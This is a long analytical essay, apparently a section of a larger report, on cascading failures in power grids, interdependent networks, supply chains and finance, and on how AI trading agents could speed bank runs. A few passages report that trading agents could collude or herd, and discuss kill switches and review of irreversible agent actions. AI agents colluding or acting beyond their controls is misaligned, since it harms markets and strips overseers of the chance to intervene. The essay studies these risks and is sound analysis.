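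In the closest quantitative study, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) modelled crop yields after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure that cut off supplies of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. They estimated that yields of four major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks, and by 35% to 48% once those stocks ran out. In some heavily industrialised farming regions, yields could fall by 75%.

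Even that loss would not by itself starve most Americans. The United States harvests about 380 million tonnes of maize a year, most of it for animal feed, ethanol and export. At 3,600 kilocalories per kilogram, the crop contains about five times the food energy that 340 million people need. A quarter of the crop would still provide enough energy for everyone, although people cannot live on maize alone for long. The greater danger is that food would not reach the cities, because trains, trucks and mills need fuel or power.

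The estimated 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico were about 0.09% of its population, so a 90% death rate would be a thousand times as high. Puerto Ricans received fuel, food and generators from outside, and most had power back well within a year. A national blackout without such help would be far deadlier, but it is hard to see how it could be a thousand times deadlier unless water and food distribution also collapsed for months.

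An estimate of millions of deaths is much easier to justify. About half a million Americans depend on dialysis, and nearly two million with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive. Most of them would die within weeks or months if clinics and medical supplies stopped completely. Contaminated water, heat and cold would add many more deaths. How much higher the toll rose would depend on whether crews could restore enough power in the first weeks to run water pumps, fuel depots and railways.

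## Whether failures in several systems can combine

Physical limits, rescue and repair may each contain an accident in one system. But an accident that spreads to a second system could disable whichever of these would have stopped it, as happened at Fukushima. A reactor that has shut down still needs electricity for cooling, and normally takes it from the grid. The earthquake cut the plant's grid connection, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. The three reactors that were running shut down as designed, but their cores melted because the power supply failed.

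As with a reactor's backups, the chance that all these limits fail together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three limits each fail in one severe accident in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one accident in a million. If the failure of the first gives each of the others a 50% chance of failing, all three fail together in one accident in 400.

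### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a simple model of this problem, which *Nature* published in 2010. It has a power grid and a communication network with equal numbers of nodes. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the same power station for electricity. A node works only if its partner works and if it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. A cascade then runs in stages:

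1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. These losses cut other power stations off from the main part of the grid, so they stop working and take their own partners down.
3. The loss of those computers cuts off more computers, which take down more power stations.
4. The process repeats until a stage causes no new failures or nothing is left.

For networks with randomly placed links, the outcome depends on k, the average number of links per node. The threshold is the share of nodes that must survive the initial failure if any main cluster is to remain:

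- single network: 1/k
- two networks that depend on each other: 2.4554/k

With four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed (a threshold of 0.25), while the coupled pair breaks up completely once about 39% have failed (a threshold of 0.614).

The coupled pair also collapses suddenly. If p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and P is the share still working at the end, the equations reduce to

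single network: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

coupled pair: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the main cluster. The coupled formula squares it because both partners need such a link. When P is small, the right side of the first formula is roughly proportional to P, so the cluster can shrink smoothly to nothing as failures increase. The right side of the second formula is roughly proportional to P², so halving a small cluster quarters the number of nodes it can support, and the cluster keeps shrinking until nothing is left. With four links per node, the smallest main cluster that can sustain itself contains 31% of all nodes, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves no main cluster at all.

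Suppose 40% of nodes fail at the start. In a single network, 53% of all nodes would still work and the damage would stop there. In the coupled pair, the working share would fall to 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36% over the first four stages, and eventually to zero. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows that close to the threshold, the working share barely changes for many stages before it falls sharply. During those stages, an operator could easily think the cascade had stopped.

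A few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they become a weakness when two networks are coupled. A hub in one network may then depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it.

Backup power reduces the danger, because a computer with its own generator does not depend on its partner. In simulations that Havlin and colleagues review, collapse was sudden when 80% of nodes depended on a partner but gradual when only 10% did. They also attribute Italy's national blackout of September 2003 to coupling between the power and communication networks, but their map of that cascade is a simulation on Italian networks, not a record of the event. European investigators traced the blackout to a Swiss power line that flashed over to a tree and to overloads on the other lines into Italy, which is an ordinary cascade within a grid.

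### When a second network stops a cascade

The communication network in this model can fail, but it never does anything useful, such as telling operators which lines are overloaded. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues included that function in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014; journal version 2017). They used data on the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and calculated how power shifts to other lines when one fails. A control centre received measurements over the communication network and could order quick cuts in supply or demand. The team then removed 5% of the nodes at random and checked how often the grid could still serve at least half its load.

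| Version of the model | How failures cross between networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Batteries keep all communications running | Grid becomes more robust |
| Non-ideal | Communication nodes can fail when their area loses power, which leaves parts of the grid without control | Grid becomes more robust |
| Vulnerable | Power equipment shuts down as soon as its communication node fails | Grid becomes less robust |

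Coupling helped in the first two versions because the control centre could relieve overloaded lines before they failed. Korkali and colleagues consider the third version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid that kind of dependence.

Their data also give a reason not to apply the random-network threshold to real grids. The Polish grid has an average of 2.42 links per node, so the coupled threshold would be 2.4554/2.42, or about 1.01. A threshold above 1 means the two networks would fragment before anything had failed, yet grids like Poland's run every day with communication networks attached.

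Without any control, however, the Polish grid was much more fragile in the more realistic model than in a simple model where failures spread only between neighbours. The more realistic model also assumes that the control centre gives the right orders. If a faulty command went to every substation, the network carrying it would spread the accident, and AI agents that link several systems could create more such routes.

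Once the batteries run out in a long blackout, a real grid comes closer to the mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues assumed.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) falls between the two results. It models two grids that can pass load to each other. Adding a few connections cut one grid's chance of a large cascade by 70%, because the other grid could absorb some of its extra load. Beyond a certain point, more connections made large cascades more likely again. The danger therefore depends on both the number of connections and whether they relieve overloads or spread failures, and many do both.

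### Growing dependence and hidden weak points

Modern economies depend on many networks. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the accumulation of useful technologies will make systems so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier suggested that humanity might discover a single technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

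The starting point is a formula for a system that needs every one of its N components, where component i fails with probability Fᵢ:

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

A system that needs all 100 of its components, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, has a 63% chance of failing. If each component has an equally reliable and independent backup, that chance drops to 1%. The argument therefore depends on whether systems lose their backups as they grow.

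Manheim gives three preconditions for a general collapse. Society must rely on complex systems that it can no longer replace with simpler ones. Failures must be rare enough that, before there is any warning, these systems outgrow anyone's ability to maintain or replace them. And failures must spread from one system to another, or start at a single point on which many systems depend.

The best evidence is for single points of failure. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same supplier further up the chain. Firms spend too little on reducing this risk because, like a reactor operator whose liability is capped, they would not bear the full loss. Moderate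 spending could even backfire by making failures rare enough for complexity to build up unnoticed.

The first precondition is the weakest. When the pigment ran short, carmakers restricted orders for some colours and sold cars in others. A dairy farmer whose inventory software is offline can count sacks by hand, although Manheim imagines a farm that cannot feed its cows in that situation. Some inputs, such as electricity, are much harder to replace, but people have partial substitutes even for these.

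Manheim also accepts that computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to survive faults. The reply is that the engineers planned for the faults they expected. The CrowdStrike accident supports this, since the product crashed computers that companies had bought it to protect. But the companies recovered, and the hypothesis includes no estimate of how soon something worse would happen. At a constant 0.01% chance per year, collapse would be almost certain eventually, but reaching even odds would take about 7,000 years.

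### When damage uses up the means of repair

An accident threatens the upper bound more directly if it consumes the resources needed to recover from it. Helbing argued in *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013) that larger systems, denser connections, thinner safety margins and rapid innovation make such accidents more likely. Tightly connected systems can also change faster than people can respond, so even competent managers may lose control without anyone making a mistake.

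Helbing illustrated the repair problem with a simulation of 2,500 nodes, most of them linked only to their neighbours. Damage spreads like an infection. Each healthy node earns one unit of money per step, and repairing a damaged node costs 80. The nodes' income pays for about 31 repairs per step when all of them are healthy, but only about 16 when half are damaged and far more need repair. Once the savings run out, the damage spreads explosively.

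The simulation shows that repair can fail abruptly, but not that it would fail in a real economy. In the model, damaged nodes earn nothing, no money comes from outside, and nobody repairs the most important nodes first. Helbing also chose the costs and infection rates to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from a real accident.

Helbing writes that a cascade could in principle do unbounded damage as the number of connected components goes to infinity. Real systems are finite, and he recommends limiting their size "to establish upper bounds to the possible scale of disaster". Designers can also add weak points that break early and isolate the damage, as fuses do. The disconnection of Spain from France in 2025 isolated a failing grid in this way. Designers can also add backups that work on different principles from the main system. On this view, an upper bound depends partly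 on design, and engineers can lose it if they stop funding these safeguards.

Outside help is the main thing missing from Helbing's simulation. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, argue that real societies may also have to do without it. They identify three trends: the economy is pressing harder on natural resources, connections are becoming denser and faster, and technologies and institutions are becoming more alike. Stress can then build slowly in several systems until they fail at about the same time. These failures can reinforce each other and spread worldwide, which would leave few unaffected regions to send money, equipment or expertise.

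Their main evidence comes from 2008. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 by June, and food prices had almost doubled since 2006. The team suggests that petrol above $4 a gallon made remote American suburbs unaffordable, which set off mortgage defaults and helped merge two separate crises.

Mortgage defaults had already made banks reluctant to lend to each other by August 2007, ten months before petrol passed $4 a gallon, so expensive fuel may have made the crisis worse but cannot have started it. The link between finance and oil also relieved some of the stress, because the recession reduced demand for oil and the price fell below $50 a barrel. Homer-Dixon and colleagues themselves credit central banks with halting the financial crisis, so the combined shock did not prevent central banks from intervening effectively.

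They also consider the objection that crises lead people to innovate and adapt. They reply that humanity's problems are becoming more severe as its ability to solve them improves, and that nobody can be sure this ability will keep up. This is reasonable, but it makes synchronous failure a possibility rather than a forecast. Their point about outside help is stronger than their account of 2008. The recoveries of Spain, Iceland and Puerto Rico all relied on help from places the accident had not reached.

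### Disasters that grow through social collapse

People's reactions can also make a disaster larger. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) describes how a disruption could reduce production by far more than the damage it does directly. A productive society needs many matched inputs, such as electricity, water, transport and medicine, and a long failure of any one can make the others useless. Cooperation may also weaken. People usually keep their promises partly because they expect to deal with each other again, but a judge whose life is at stake may take a bribe. Others then expect theft to go unpunished and stop investing in anything that could be stolen.

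Hanson looks for signs of social collapse in the tail exponents of natural disasters. For earthquakes, the exponent is about 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths. For hurricanes, it is 0.98 for financial losses and 0.58 for deaths. The lower exponents mean that the largest events account for a greater share of the deaths than of the energy or financial loss. This could be a sign of collapse, although Hanson notes that it need not be. Deaths also vary because some earthquakes strike crowded cities with weak buildings and others strike empty land.

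A power law for deaths has to stop at the size of the population. If S is the number of deaths that the power law would predict and T is the total population, Hanson estimates the actual number, D, from

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small disasters, D is almost equal to S. If S equals the whole population, half die. In Hanson's example of a disaster near the threshold of extinction, only one in fifty of those who survive the direct effects survives the social collapse that follows. But that ratio comes from a line on a graph that Hanson calls speculative, and he calls the analysis "very crude". The data behind the example describe wars and earthquakes rather than accidents in engineered systems.

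Most of the deaths from Hurricane Maria came after the storm, which supports one part of the idea. But people died mainly because services failed, while the government and courts kept working. Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that survivors usually help each other and that looting is uncommon. But most of those disasters had undamaged places nearby, so they are weaker evidence of how people would behave if no help were coming.

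### Political harm after financial crises

Financial crises have changed how people vote. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compared voting after banking crises with voting after ordinary recessions, using 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, enough to take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. The far left did not gain as much. Governments' majorities shrank and street protests increased. Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and severe slumps without a banking crisis had much weaker effects.

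This is another way one accident can weaken a limit on the harm from the next, because a divided parliament may be slow to approve a rescue. But most of the effects are temporary. According to Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism*, the same researchers found that far-right voting was no longer significantly above its historical average after ten years.

In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues compared German towns after Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931. Comparing towns within one country makes it easier to separate the effects of a banking crisis from those of other national events than comparing countries does. The researchers measured each town's exposure to Danatbank using records of which banks served 5,610 companies. Incomes fell by 14% on average, and by 7.8 percentage points more in exposed towns.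 Exposure also added up to 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote between September 1930 and July 1932, about 15% of the party's average gain. In towns with a long history of antisemitism, exposure added 6 points.

The study's design is strong because exposed towns had not been moving towards the Nazis any faster than other towns before the bank failed. The study also shows that economic loss was not enough by itself to cause the surge in Nazi votes. Dresdner Bank failed at the same time and did similar economic damage, but its failure brought no comparable surge. Nazi propaganda had concentrated on Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt.

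A comparison between towns cannot measure how the crisis affected the whole country. The Nazis won 37% of the national vote in July 1932 and would still have been the largest party with 2.9 points less. But the crisis probably also moved voters toward the Nazis in towns with no link to Danatbank, and the comparison leaves that effect out.

The Second World War is best left out of the severity figure for the banking crisis because the war was deliberate. Homer-Dixon and colleagues define a crisis by direct and fairly rapid harm, which would also exclude a war that began eight years later. Counting the whole war would raise the record for deaths from a financial accident to about 70 million. Counting only the crisis's contribution is a better way to think about responsibility, but nobody knows how much the crisis raised the probability of the war. If the increase was five percentage points,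 the crisis's share would be 3.5 million expected deaths.

Financial crises do not usually lead to war. VoxEU's *The political aftermath of financial crises* refers to more than 100 financial crises since 1870, and very few of them plausibly contributed to a major war.

### Large shocks without a general collapse

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether many systems fail together under stress, although it was not an accident in an engineered system. In early 2020 it disrupted hospitals, schools, airlines, factories and financial markets within a few weeks. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Shortages spread along supply chains, and a lack of computer chips cut car production by millions of vehicles. Yet world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the following year. Electricity, telephone and food supplies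 kept running in most places.

The pandemic is good evidence that a connected world does not collapse under every sufficiently broad shock. Some connections made it easier to survive, since office staff could work from home and researchers could share the virus's genetic sequence within days of decoding it. But the pandemic left power lines and factories undamaged. Governments also chose which businesses to close and could keep power stations and food shops open, whereas a cascade disrupts services regardless of how essential they are. Rich countries borrowed heavily to replace lost incomes, so they would enter another such shock with more debt.

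Germany and Japan at the end of the Second World War are a harsher test, because bombing had wrecked their cities, railways and factories together. Hunger was widespread, but by the mid-1950s both West Germany and Japan were producing more than before the war. Both countries kept enough of their skills and institutions to use what remained, which fits Hanson's observation that societies good at coordination can recover quickly from physical destruction. They also received food and money from the United States, whose farms and factories were intact. No modern industrial society has had to rebuild after destruction on that scale without help from an undamaged country.

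## AI agents in finance and the time left for a rescue

A financial rescue has to arrive before too many firms have failed. Officials announced the main American measures of 2008 between one day and about four weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. AI agents could move money faster than investors did in 2008, which would leave officials less time to agree on a rescue. But a stock market crash in 2010 and a bank run in 2023 were very fast even without AI agents.

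### The flash crash and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

American share prices were falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the fund manager's program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

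The exchange's software then halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, a few to a penny, but by about 3 p.m. most were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that day, so manipulation may have contributed, but the regulators attributed most of the speed of the fall to ordinary programs reacting to each other.

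On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Its customers were mostly technology firms and their investors, who talked to each other constantly, and most of their money was above the insured limit. On Thursday they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but California's banking regulator closed it that morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had withdrawn less than $17 billion over ten days.

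The Fed could lend to Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank could not hand over enough of its bonds as security in time. After the bank was closed, the authorities had a weekend to decide what to do, and on Sunday evening they guaranteed all of the bank's deposits. But some markets trade around the clock, including the one for USDC, a digital token that its issuer backs with dollars and US government debt. The issuer had $3.3 billion of those dollars at the failed bank. The token fell from $1 to about 88 cents on Saturday and recovered after the guarantee.

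| Accident | Speed of the loss | What stopped it | When the response came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | More than 5% in four and a half minutes | Automatic pause in trading | Within minutes |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | $42 billion in one day | Guarantee of all deposits | 4 days after the bank announced its loss |
| US money market funds, 2008 | About $300 billion in a week | Treasury guarantee | 4 days after Lehman's bankruptcy |
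| British government bonds, 2022 | A week of forced sales | Bond purchases by the Bank of England | 5 days after the tax cuts |

The automatic response came within minutes, while the three rescues that needed human decisions each took four or five days. Officials have sometimes acted faster, as when the Fed lent to AIG the day after Lehman failed.

The British bond market also offers some evidence that the speed of sales can matter more than their size. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds sold about twice as many British government bonds in spring 2026 as insurers and pension funds had sold in 2022 before the central bank stepped in. The market coped in 2026, when the sales took a month, but broke down in 2022, when they took a week. The bonds sold in 2022 were more sensitive to interest rates. Adjusted for that, the 2022 sales were 80% as large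 as those in 2026, and the market had to absorb risk more than three times as fast. Conditions were also better in 2026, because other investors were willing to buy and new rules had made pension funds hold larger reserves of cash and easily sold assets.

### How faster investors change the threshold for a run

Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank run allows two outcomes but can't predict which will happen. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a global game, a later kind of model that can predict when investors will run. After a shock, each investor, human or AI, chooses to run or stay. The strength of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors who can leave before it fails. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running neither costs nor pays anything.

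Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An investor who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others will run, and so treats every share from none to all as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, and the expected gain from staying is bθ − c. This is zero at

θ* = c/b

If staying costs 1 and pays 2, the threshold is 0.5, so investors run whenever the system could not survive half of them leaving.

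Danielsson and Uthemann then add three features of AI. One is better information, which leaves the threshold where it was but makes investors' behaviour on either side of it more uniform. Fewer investors run because of a misleading estimate when the system is stronger than the threshold, and nearly all of them run when it is weaker. The model therefore predicts calmer markets after small shocks and more complete runs after large ones.

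Shared information is less benign, because agents that use similar data and models may all rely on the same public signal. If that signal is precise enough relative to each investor's private information, the model again allows two outcomes, as Diamond and Dybvig's does, and shared news can determine which one occurs.

Speed moves the threshold itself. Suppose a share μ of investors are AI agents, which always get out if they try, while humans succeed only with probability p. Then

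θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 if all investors are human, 0.40 if half are AI agents and 0.50 if all are. A system that could survive 35% of investors leaving would be safe only in the first case.

The formula also implies a limit on how much harm speed can do. Replacing every human with an AI agent raises the threshold by a factor of 1/p, so if humans already get out nine times in ten, AI raises it by at most 11%. Silicon Valley Bank's customers moved a quarter of its deposits in a day using only their phones, so agents would probably make more difference where selling is still slow, as it is for many corporate bonds. The model may also overstate the effect because it assumes that every agent gets out, however many there are. In a real run, agents would compete to get out first, and some would be too late.

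Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the likelihood of a crisis also depends on how well authorities engage with AI. This part of their argument is informal because their equations don't include the authorities as players, but a small extension of the model can illustrate it. If a central bank has promised to replace the funding of a share g of investors, the system can survive θ + g of them leaving, and the threshold falls by g. In the example, a promise to replace 10% would cancel the effect of turning half the investors into AI agents. Investors have to believe the promise before they choose, because a loan that arrives the next day, even a larger one, leaves the threshold unchanged.

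The model assumes that AI agents rationally maximise profit, but laboratory tests cast some doubt on this. Trading agents built on large language models tended to follow their instructions even when doing so lost money. In simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw, agents that had learned by trial and error withdrew too readily when default was a risk. Agents built on language models held more varied beliefs, which made them harder to predict but also less likely to act together. The design of the agents may therefore matter as much as their speed.

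Even well-designed agents may fail in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that as AI does well on routine tasks, firms will come to trust it with decisions for which past data are a poor guide. Financial crises are rare and differ in their details, and nobody can learn from past data how a future finance minister will react to one. This is a good reason to doubt an agent's judgement in a panic, though human traders have the same problem.

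### Losses that more agents do not dilute

In a run, each agent may be responding sensibly to a real danger. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, also consider what happens when many agents are wrong at once. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, at the Cleveland Fed and the Board of Governors, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. It starts from the way banks estimate losses on loans, which is to multiply the chance of default by the share lost and the amount lent. For an AI agent the equivalent is

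expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

where the blast radius is how much the action can reach. If an agent has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault, the fault destroys 5% of whatever it touches and the agent controls $200 million, the expected harm is $100,000 a year.

With many agents, the outcome depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, then on the worst 1% of days just under 2% of agents fail in a group of 1,000, and about 1.3% in a group of 10,000. The larger group is safer because the failures average out. Suppose instead that all the agents run on one AI model, which has a 1% daily chance of failing. On the worst 1% of days every agent fails, whether there are 1,000 or 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee call this a floor, because adding agents cannot bring the loss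 below it.

Using several models lowers the floor. If the agents were divided equally among ten models that failed independently, an average of about 14% of agents would fail on the worst 1% of days. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend acting before problems occur to limit how much the financial system depends on any single model. Using ten models would help less if they had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

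Agents can also fail together because they copy each other. In the simplest model of this, each agent responds to a shock directly and then adds a fraction d of the average response of the others. The total response is 1/(1 − d) times the direct response, or twice as large at d = 0.5 and ten times as large at d = 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if agents defer to each other more under stress, they can fail together even when they share no model and face no common shock.

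Their strongest claim concerns events that nobody can reverse. They prove that the probability of such an event depends only on the underlying rate at which it occurs, and is the same whatever the authorities do to monitor agents and intervene while they run. If that rate is λ per year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

At λ = 1%, this is just under 10% over ten years. Only measures that lower λ in advance, such as removing an agent's ability to take the action, would change it.

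The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. If a check caught a share q of these actions before they took effect, the rate would fall to (1 − q)λ. A check that caught 90% would cut the ten-year chance from almost 10% to about 1%.

The design of a financial system partly determines whether review can intercept an action. American brokers must already run automatic checks that block orders above set limits before they reach an exchange. Share trades in the United States settle one day after the parties agree to them, which leaves some time to correct a mistake. A payment over Fedwire, the Fed's system for large transfers, is final as soon as the Fed processes it, but the sending bank could hold unusual payments for an hour before submitting them. Nagaraj and Lee would probably class such a delay as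 prevention. If so, their result is sound but narrower than it first appears, because it means only that watching agents does not help when nobody can act on what they see before the damage is done.

The monograph also doesn't establish how high the floor is, because its numbers are illustrative and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real data as an open problem. The floor is a reason to expect some losses that diversification will not remove, but it is not an upper bound on losses. The size of the losses that remain depends on how much money firms let agents built on the same model control.

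### How far firms have handed over control

So far that amount appears to be small. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reported that in October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending and trading. One reason was that firms considered it too hard to interpret and predict. But the Financial Policy Committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. It also noted that a firm might adopt agents that raised its profits but made markets more prone to sharp falls.

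Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a similar account in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra on 30 June. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for research and other lower-risk tasks, but that this could change quickly. She suggested that researchers explore an emergency stop, comparable to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce a plan for one. Seers, in the Reuters article *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, nevertheless saw a possible shift in policy, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

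By November Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control agents, whether singly or in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the committee's view that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. The committee still considered their use in systemically important functions to be limited.

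A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how far firms have gone. Business Quarter's figures are for firms that answered the full survey:

| Role of the agents | Share of firms using them |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

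These percentages count firms, not the money their agents control. They could understate the risk if the 2% included one very large bank, and would overstate it if most of the 46% used agents only to sort documents.

Central banks have begun to test how agents behave in a crisis. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described a letter in which Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank's tests would focus on herding, in which agents copy each other or react alike. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents built on language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers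 plan to compare these agents with ones that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes them act alike and to test interventions. The work was still under way in late November and is meant to produce a proof-of-concept report. Even a successful simulation would not settle how agents behave with real money or with designs that firms keep secret.

International bodies have concentrated on how individual firms and payment systems should use AI. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, has drawn up 12 practices for firms, covering areas such as testing, management oversight and incident handling. The International Monetary Fund has pointed out that AI systems give variable outputs, while a payment system has to produce predictable and legally certain ones. This work could make faults rarer, but it does not give authorities a way to stop a run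 by agents that are working correctly.

### Cancelling trades, closing markets and speeding up officials

An AI agent can place an order in milliseconds, but exchanges can still cancel the resulting trade. This helps only with obvious errors. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., so they did not reverse sales made at half the 2:40 price.

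Knight Capital, an American broker, lost about $460 million under such rules in August 2012, when a faulty installation of its trading software sent out millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The orders affected about 150 stocks, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six. Knight survived only because outside investors put in new money within days. Other traders gained much of what Knight lost, so the damage to the economy was tiny. It would have been larger if many brokers had been running the same software.

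Authorities can also close markets and banks. President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank on 6 March 1933, and those that officials judged sound began to reopen a week later. Depositors then put back much of the cash they had taken out. Closing a bank stops withdrawals by AI agents as well as by people. Closing Silicon Valley Bank likewise halted a run that officials could not keep up with and gave them a weekend to negotiate. But payment systems and digital tokens increasingly operate at all hours, so in a future run officials may get such a pause only if they order one.

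Trading halts can make a panic worse if traders see them coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that ended share trading for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached the limit on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, apparently because investors hurried to sell before the halt. Regulators then suspended the rule. AI agents would be well suited to selling ahead of a halt, so an emergency stop for AI trading would need a trigger they could not easily anticipate.

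Business Quarter reports that some banks already restrict outside companies' automated access to customers' accounts. This would also slow a run by customers' agents, but competition may weaken the restrictions if customers want the convenience of automated access.

Danielsson and Uthemann would rather make the authorities respond faster. They propose that central banks and regulators build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms and set up lending facilities that open automatically in a crisis. The connections might let a regulator ask in advance how firms' agents would respond to a shock. Automatic lending addresses the timing problem most directly, because investors would know about it before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

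However, much of the delay in past rescues came from law and politics. A computer can value a bank's bonds in seconds, and better preparation might have got Silicon Valley Bank its loan on the Thursday. But the boards of two agencies and the Treasury secretary had to approve the guarantee that ended the run, and in 2008 Congress took two weeks to pass the rescue law. Legislators could delegate such decisions to officials or to an automatic rule, but either change would increase moral hazard.

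### The loss that would remain

If AI agents withdrew deposits too fast for officials to arrange a rescue, officials would have to close the banks and work one out afterwards. The direct loss from a one-week closure would be less than a week's output, or about 2% of a year's, because most people could keep working and some purchases would only be delayed. The harm would rise steeply if the closure lasted much longer or if people could not pay for food.

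Banks that failed or stopped lending would do more lasting damage. Judging roughly from Blinder and Zandi's model of the 2008 crisis, US output might have fallen by about 6.5% instead of 4% if agents had made every financial measure arrive too late but Congress had still been able to spend money. A larger initial shock would do more harm.

A faster panic does not necessarily cause a deeper slump. The American bank runs of the Great Depression spread through queues and rumours between late 1930 and early 1933, yet the slump was far deeper than the one after the faster panic of 2008. Officials in the 1930s had plenty of time to respond and used it badly. After a run that lasted minutes, the factories, houses and loans would still exist, and a government could put new capital into banks the following month. Premise 4 of the bounding argument, that AI agents leave the limits in place, is therefore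 only partly right for finance. Agents could make the first failures harder to prevent, but a government would still be able to repair the banking system later.

A government's ability to fund a rescue depends on investors' willingness to hold its debt. The November edition of the Bank of England's report noted that public debt was still rising relative to output around the world, which reduces governments' capacity to respond to shocks. If AI agents sold government bonds as quickly as they withdrew deposits, the run would spread to the debt that funds rescues. A central bank could buy the bonds, as the Bank of England did in 2022, but only while investors trusted its currency.

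If a widely shared model had a fault, firms might have to switch off the agents that process payments and approve loans. Money from a central bank would not replace those agents. The firms would need another model without the same fault, or enough staff who still knew how to do the work.

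## AI agents in grids and networks, and the work of repair

A bank can close for a weekend while officials arrange a rescue, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second. AI agents in grids and computer networks could do harm before anyone had time to respond. They could also affect repair, which has so far kept even the largest blackouts temporary.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

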